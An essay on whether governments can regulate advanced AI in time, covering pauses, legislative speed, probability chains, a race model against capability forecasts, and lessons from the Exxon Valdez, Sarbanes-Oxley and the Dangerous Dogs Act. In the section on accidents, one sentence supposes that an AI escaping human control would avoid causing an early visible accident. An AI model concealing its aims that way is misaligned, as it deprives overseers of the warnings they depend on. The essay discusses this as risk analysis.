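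| Implementation | 3 months: California's SB 53 | 40 months: the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| Enforcement | 3 weeks: from the AI Office gaining its powers to its first formal questions | 12 months: from the start of duties for general-purpose models to the power to enforce them |

The quick examples add up to about 14 months, which is optimistic because no government has done all four that quickly for the same rule. Two weeks is enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon, and six weeks would cover a month of government testing, but neither is long enough to pass a law. The year or two that Amodei wants would be enough for a new law at the quickest pace. But Gould and Bostock estimate that the waiting period he proposes would delay the most dangerous systems by only about four months.

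If a triggered rule is already in force, a pause only has to last long enough to test the model and act on the result. Sixty to ninety days might be enough. A pause that short does little for governments that only start drafting rules when it begins.

Making advanced AI safe may take much longer than passing a law. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level requires slowing AI development for many years, and that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. A legislature could therefore pass a law in 14 months, before there is a safety method for it to require.

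### The case against pausing

A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies paused until a new law passed, they could lose that whole lead, even if the law passed as quickly as possible.

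Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, and the methods and weights they could steal would be less advanced. This argument is plausible while China is behind, but it weakens as Chinese companies catch up. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, negotiate with China during the pause, and resume slowly if the talks fail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, propose an agreement led by both countries that would limit large training runs and dangerous research.

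An agreement to slow AI development needs a way to catch cheating. Emre Kazim's *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to monitor each other's compliance with their 1972 limits on nuclear weapons. Kazim would put verification ahead of slowing down, because outside inspection can coexist with a market that rewards speed, while collective restraint works against that market's incentives. Inspection alone, however, would tell the public more precisely how fast companies are developing AI without slowing them down.

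If AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers expect, delay would also lead to preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A cap on capabilities research would reduce this harm, since doctors and biologists could keep using existing models, but it would delay any cure that needs a better model.

Governments might also waste the time that a pause gives them. An open-ended pause would remove the kind of deadline that made the EU act quickly on the Digital Omnibus. A pause with a fixed end date would set such a deadline, as long as legislators believed that the companies would resume development when it ended.

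## Whether governments will act in time

A pause would give governments more time, but they would still have to use it. People who confidently predict that governments will regulate AI in time, or that they will fail to, usually assume that several separate developments will all favor their prediction. Writing out those assumptions makes both predictions easier to judge.

### What optimists assume

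Optimists predict that governments will step in before AI does severe harm. In the most obvious version of this story, six things happen:

1. Officials notice the danger. Many already have. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported on a survey of current and former American officials, dozens of whom saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI.
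2. Enough of them agree on a response. This looks harder. None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee in Congress by mid-September had reached the House floor. Bremmer (2026), in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, sees the United States and China heading for confrontation over AI, not cooperation.
3. They have the legal authority to act. The European Commission can restrict a model, while Britain's AI Security Institute can't even demand to see one.
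4. They have the capacity to use that authority, including staff who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.
5. They move before the harm becomes irreversible, for example before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model.
6. The measure they choose works.

### What pessimists assume

Pessimists predict that governments will act too late or not at all. They make four assumptions:

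1. The time is short. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.
2. No emergency power is strong enough. The US government took Fable 5 offline in a day, so this is false for a closed model run by an American company. It is much closer to the truth for a model whose weights anyone can download.
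3. Companies will not hold back. Several executives had endorsed slowing down by September, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training. But their delays lasted days or weeks.
4. Late action is useless. This is true of published weights and perhaps of an AI system that has escaped human control. It is false of biased hiring software, which a court can order a company to stop using.

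### Multiplying the steps

Suppose someone thinks each of the optimists' six steps is 80% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The same person might also think each of the pessimists' four assumptions is 80% likely. If those are independent too, the chance that all four hold is only 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

If a severe danger arises, governments either act in time or they don't, so these two chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 67%. The missing third consists of possibilities that neither list includes. A president might act alone, without the agreement in the optimists' second step, or governments might have plenty of time and strong powers but choose a rule that doesn't work.

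Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, calls this way of arriving at a small number the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, his chance of passing the last two was 25% by the same method and 74% on prediction markets, and he went on to win the nomination.

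Yudkowsky describes three errors behind such forecasts. People estimate the later steps without adjusting for what they would learn if the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook possible other routes to the same result. And they avoid very high probabilities, so they can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. For example, someone could split "enough of them agree" into the House, the Senate, the president and the courts. With nine steps at 80% each instead of six, the optimists' chance would fall to 13% without any change in the political situation.

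Treating the six steps as independent substantially understates the chance that all of them happen. If Congress has just passed a strong AI law, voters are probably alarmed, which also makes it easier to fund testers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that politicians come to take AI very seriously. If they do, each step is 95% likely. If they don't, each is 65% likely. Each step is still 80% likely on average, but the chance of all six is 41%, compared with 26% if the steps were independent.

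The pessimists' assumptions are also linked. If AI improves very quickly, governments have less time to act, companies have more to lose by holding back, and late action is less likely to help. Applying the same correction to their four assumptions raises their chance from 41% to 50%.

The pseudonymous TFD, in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that anyone can make an event look likely by adding up many routes to it and slightly overestimating each. Suppose Washington, Brussels and Beijing each have a 26% chance of stopping a danger. Adding these gives 78%, and a fourth government would bring the total above 100%. The correct formula for independent chances gives 60%, but that is still too high because these chances aren't independent. A danger hidden inside one company's servers is likely to escape all three governments. Pessimists make the same mistake when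 they list the ways a government can fail and treat each as a separate chance of failure.

Some people dispute that multiplying steps is a fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The multiplication is valid if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but that is hard to do honestly for a world very different from the present one.

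Regardless of any of this, the lists can be used to limit how confident each side should be, because a chain of steps can never be more likely than its least likely step. If governments have only a 30% chance of acting before some harm becomes irreversible, optimists can't claim more than a 30% chance that governments will prevent it, however likely the other steps are. The same limit applies to pessimists. Their least likely assumption is probably that no emergency power is strong enough, at least while the most capable models are closed and run by companies that obey orders.

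### A race between a rule and a capability

The lists say little about timing. A simple way to include it is to imagine a race between an effective rule and a dangerous capability. Suppose the rule has the same small chance of arriving each day, however long people have already waited for it, and the same is true of the capability. Statisticians say that such waiting times are exponentially distributed. If the two are also independent, then

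chance that the rule comes first = C / (C + R)

where C is the average time until the capability arrives and R is the average time until the rule does. With five years for the rule, about what the EU needed to get from its AI Act proposal to enforcement against model makers, and two years for the capability, the chance is 2/7, or 29%. On any given day the capability is two and a half times as likely to arrive as the rule, so it wins five races out of seven.

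If a crisis cuts the average time for the rule to six months, the chance that the rule comes before the capability rises to 80%. This assumes that the crisis has already happened. If the crisis instead takes two years to arrive on average, there is a one in six chance that the rule comes before both the crisis and the capability. There is a five in twelve chance that the crisis comes first, after which the rule has its 80% chance. TheQtotal chance that the rule comes before the capability is then 50%.

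The model also overstates the chance that slow governments will act in time. It assumes exponential waiting times, so a rule that takes five years on average sometimes arrives within months, whereas real bills have to go through drafting, votes and transition periods. If the rule took exactly five years, its chance of coming first would be 8%, not 29%. For a rule that takes exactly six months, the chance would be 78%, almost the same as with exponential waiting times.

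The two times aren't independent, either. Fast progress in AI frightens politicians into acting sooner, but it also gives AI companies more money for lobbying. A rule may slow the capability down, and harm may come long after the capability does, which would give governments more time than the model assumes. Finally, the model counts the race as won once an effective rule exists, so it leaves out the optimists' sixth step. If a rule has only a 50% chance of working, the 80% becomes 40%.

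### When the capability might arrive

Criminals can already use AI to break into computers. The forecasts that matter now concern much more powerful systems. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In the race model, a 35% chance corresponds to an average wait of about two and a half years, and a 65% chance to about one year. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports similar revisions by other experts. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

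Other estimates are slower. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how slowly people and organisations change. The last row of the table represents a view like theirs with an average wait of twenty years, a number chosen only for illustration.

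| Forecast | Average wait for the capability | Chance the rule comes first if it takes 5 years on average | If it takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 65% before 2028 | 1 year | 17% | 67% |
| Sentinel, even odds by mid-2028 | 2¼ years | 31% | 82% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35% before 2028 | 2½ years | 33% | 83% |
| Redwood Research, just under 30% by the end of 2028 | 6 years | 55% | 92% |
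| Slow change in organisations (illustration) | 20 years | 80% | 98% |

The forecasts concern different abilities, and none of them gives a date when AI becomes dangerous. Still, much of the disagreement about whether governments will act in time is disagreement about AI. Two people can agree about how governments work, but the one who expects a twenty-year wait may think slow governments will probably manage, while the one who expects one year may think even quick governments might not.

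Forecasts of catastrophe itself vary even more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. These numbers shouldn't be used in the race model, because an expert who says 2% may think AI is harmless, or may think it is very dangerous but expect governments to prevent the worst.

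The forecasters also change their minds quickly. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median date of 2028 for AI of roughly human ability. That November it was about 2030, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026 Kokotajlo and others had moved closer to FutureSearch, a more cautious group that expected superhuman programmers in 2032. Then the forecasts moved earlier again. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the project's computer model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's estimate. They deserve credit for publishing this, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the new dates.

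Most people have recently underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated it. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

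But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Given this record, regulators have reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously for harms that depend on what the best models can do, such as loss of control, but much less reason for harms that depend on how widely firms use the models.

### Whether accidents speed governments up

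In the race model, much depends on whether a crisis makes governments act faster. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares how American politicians responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He uses the term "focusing events" for sudden disasters that the public and politicians learn about at the same time. These events change policy more when an organised group already has proposals ready. Engineers and scientists used earthquakes to push for better preparation, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

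Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The accident broke the deadlock, and seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law with no votes against its final version. But the act gave shipowners 25 years, until 2015, to finish replacing single-hull tankers.

AI accidents have produced a similar mix of fast and slow responses. Within four days of the November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Burnham ordered an investigation, an expert review of the department and a review of cyber defences across government, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026). The international safeguards he wants are much further off, with a target of the G20 summit in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham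 actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI that can replace the best researchers will probably arrive around then or earlier.

The United States has also been slow to legislate. The attack on Hugging Face led to questions from Brussels, a lawsuit in California and a voluntary accord at the White House, but almost five months later Congress had passed no law in response. The EU's ban on nudification apps took eleven months. Six months therefore looks optimistic for a new statute, even after a scandal. If the rule instead takes one year on average and the capability takes two, the rule has a 67% chance of coming first.

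Relying on accidents to prompt regulation also assumes that a small accident will come before a large one and resemble it. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which happen often and vary in size, but less so for an engineered epidemic. An AI system trying to escape human control would have good reason to avoid causing a visible accident first.

### Laws made in a hurry

A frightened legislature may pass the wrong law. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and within eight months Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that legislators had adopted existing proposals with little regard for whether they would prevent fraud. For example, the act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies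 they audit, although most studies she reviewed had found that such work did not make audits worse.

Romano's verdict may be too harsh. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved and that compliance costs had fallen, though they could not show that the act was the cause.

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a clearer failure. Parliament passed it about two months after a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl. The act banned four types of dog. Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail (1996) compared the bites a hospital treated before the act and two years after it, and found no sign that the act had protected people. Most of the bites came from dogs the act didn't cover.

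A law written in response to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions could go wrong in the same way. Burnham told members of Parliament that it was an "AI-enabled attack" but did not explain what the AI had done, and Downing Street's statement was more cautious (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The National Cyber Security Centre had recently stressed that AI-assisted attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. If that was true here too, requiring departments to fix their software faster might protect more people than restricting a particular model.

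Rushing can still be the better choice when time is short. In the race model, if the capability is expected to take two years, a rule expected to take six months has an 80% chance of coming first, and one expected to take five years has a 29% chance. Even if the slow rule were certain to work, the quick one would be more likely to prevent the harm if it had at least a 36% chance of working. This ignores the harm of being stuck with a bad law, which can be serious. Legislators can reduce that risk by working out the details before an accident. Congress could pass the Oil Pollution Act quickly because it had already spent more than a decade arguing about what such a law should contain.
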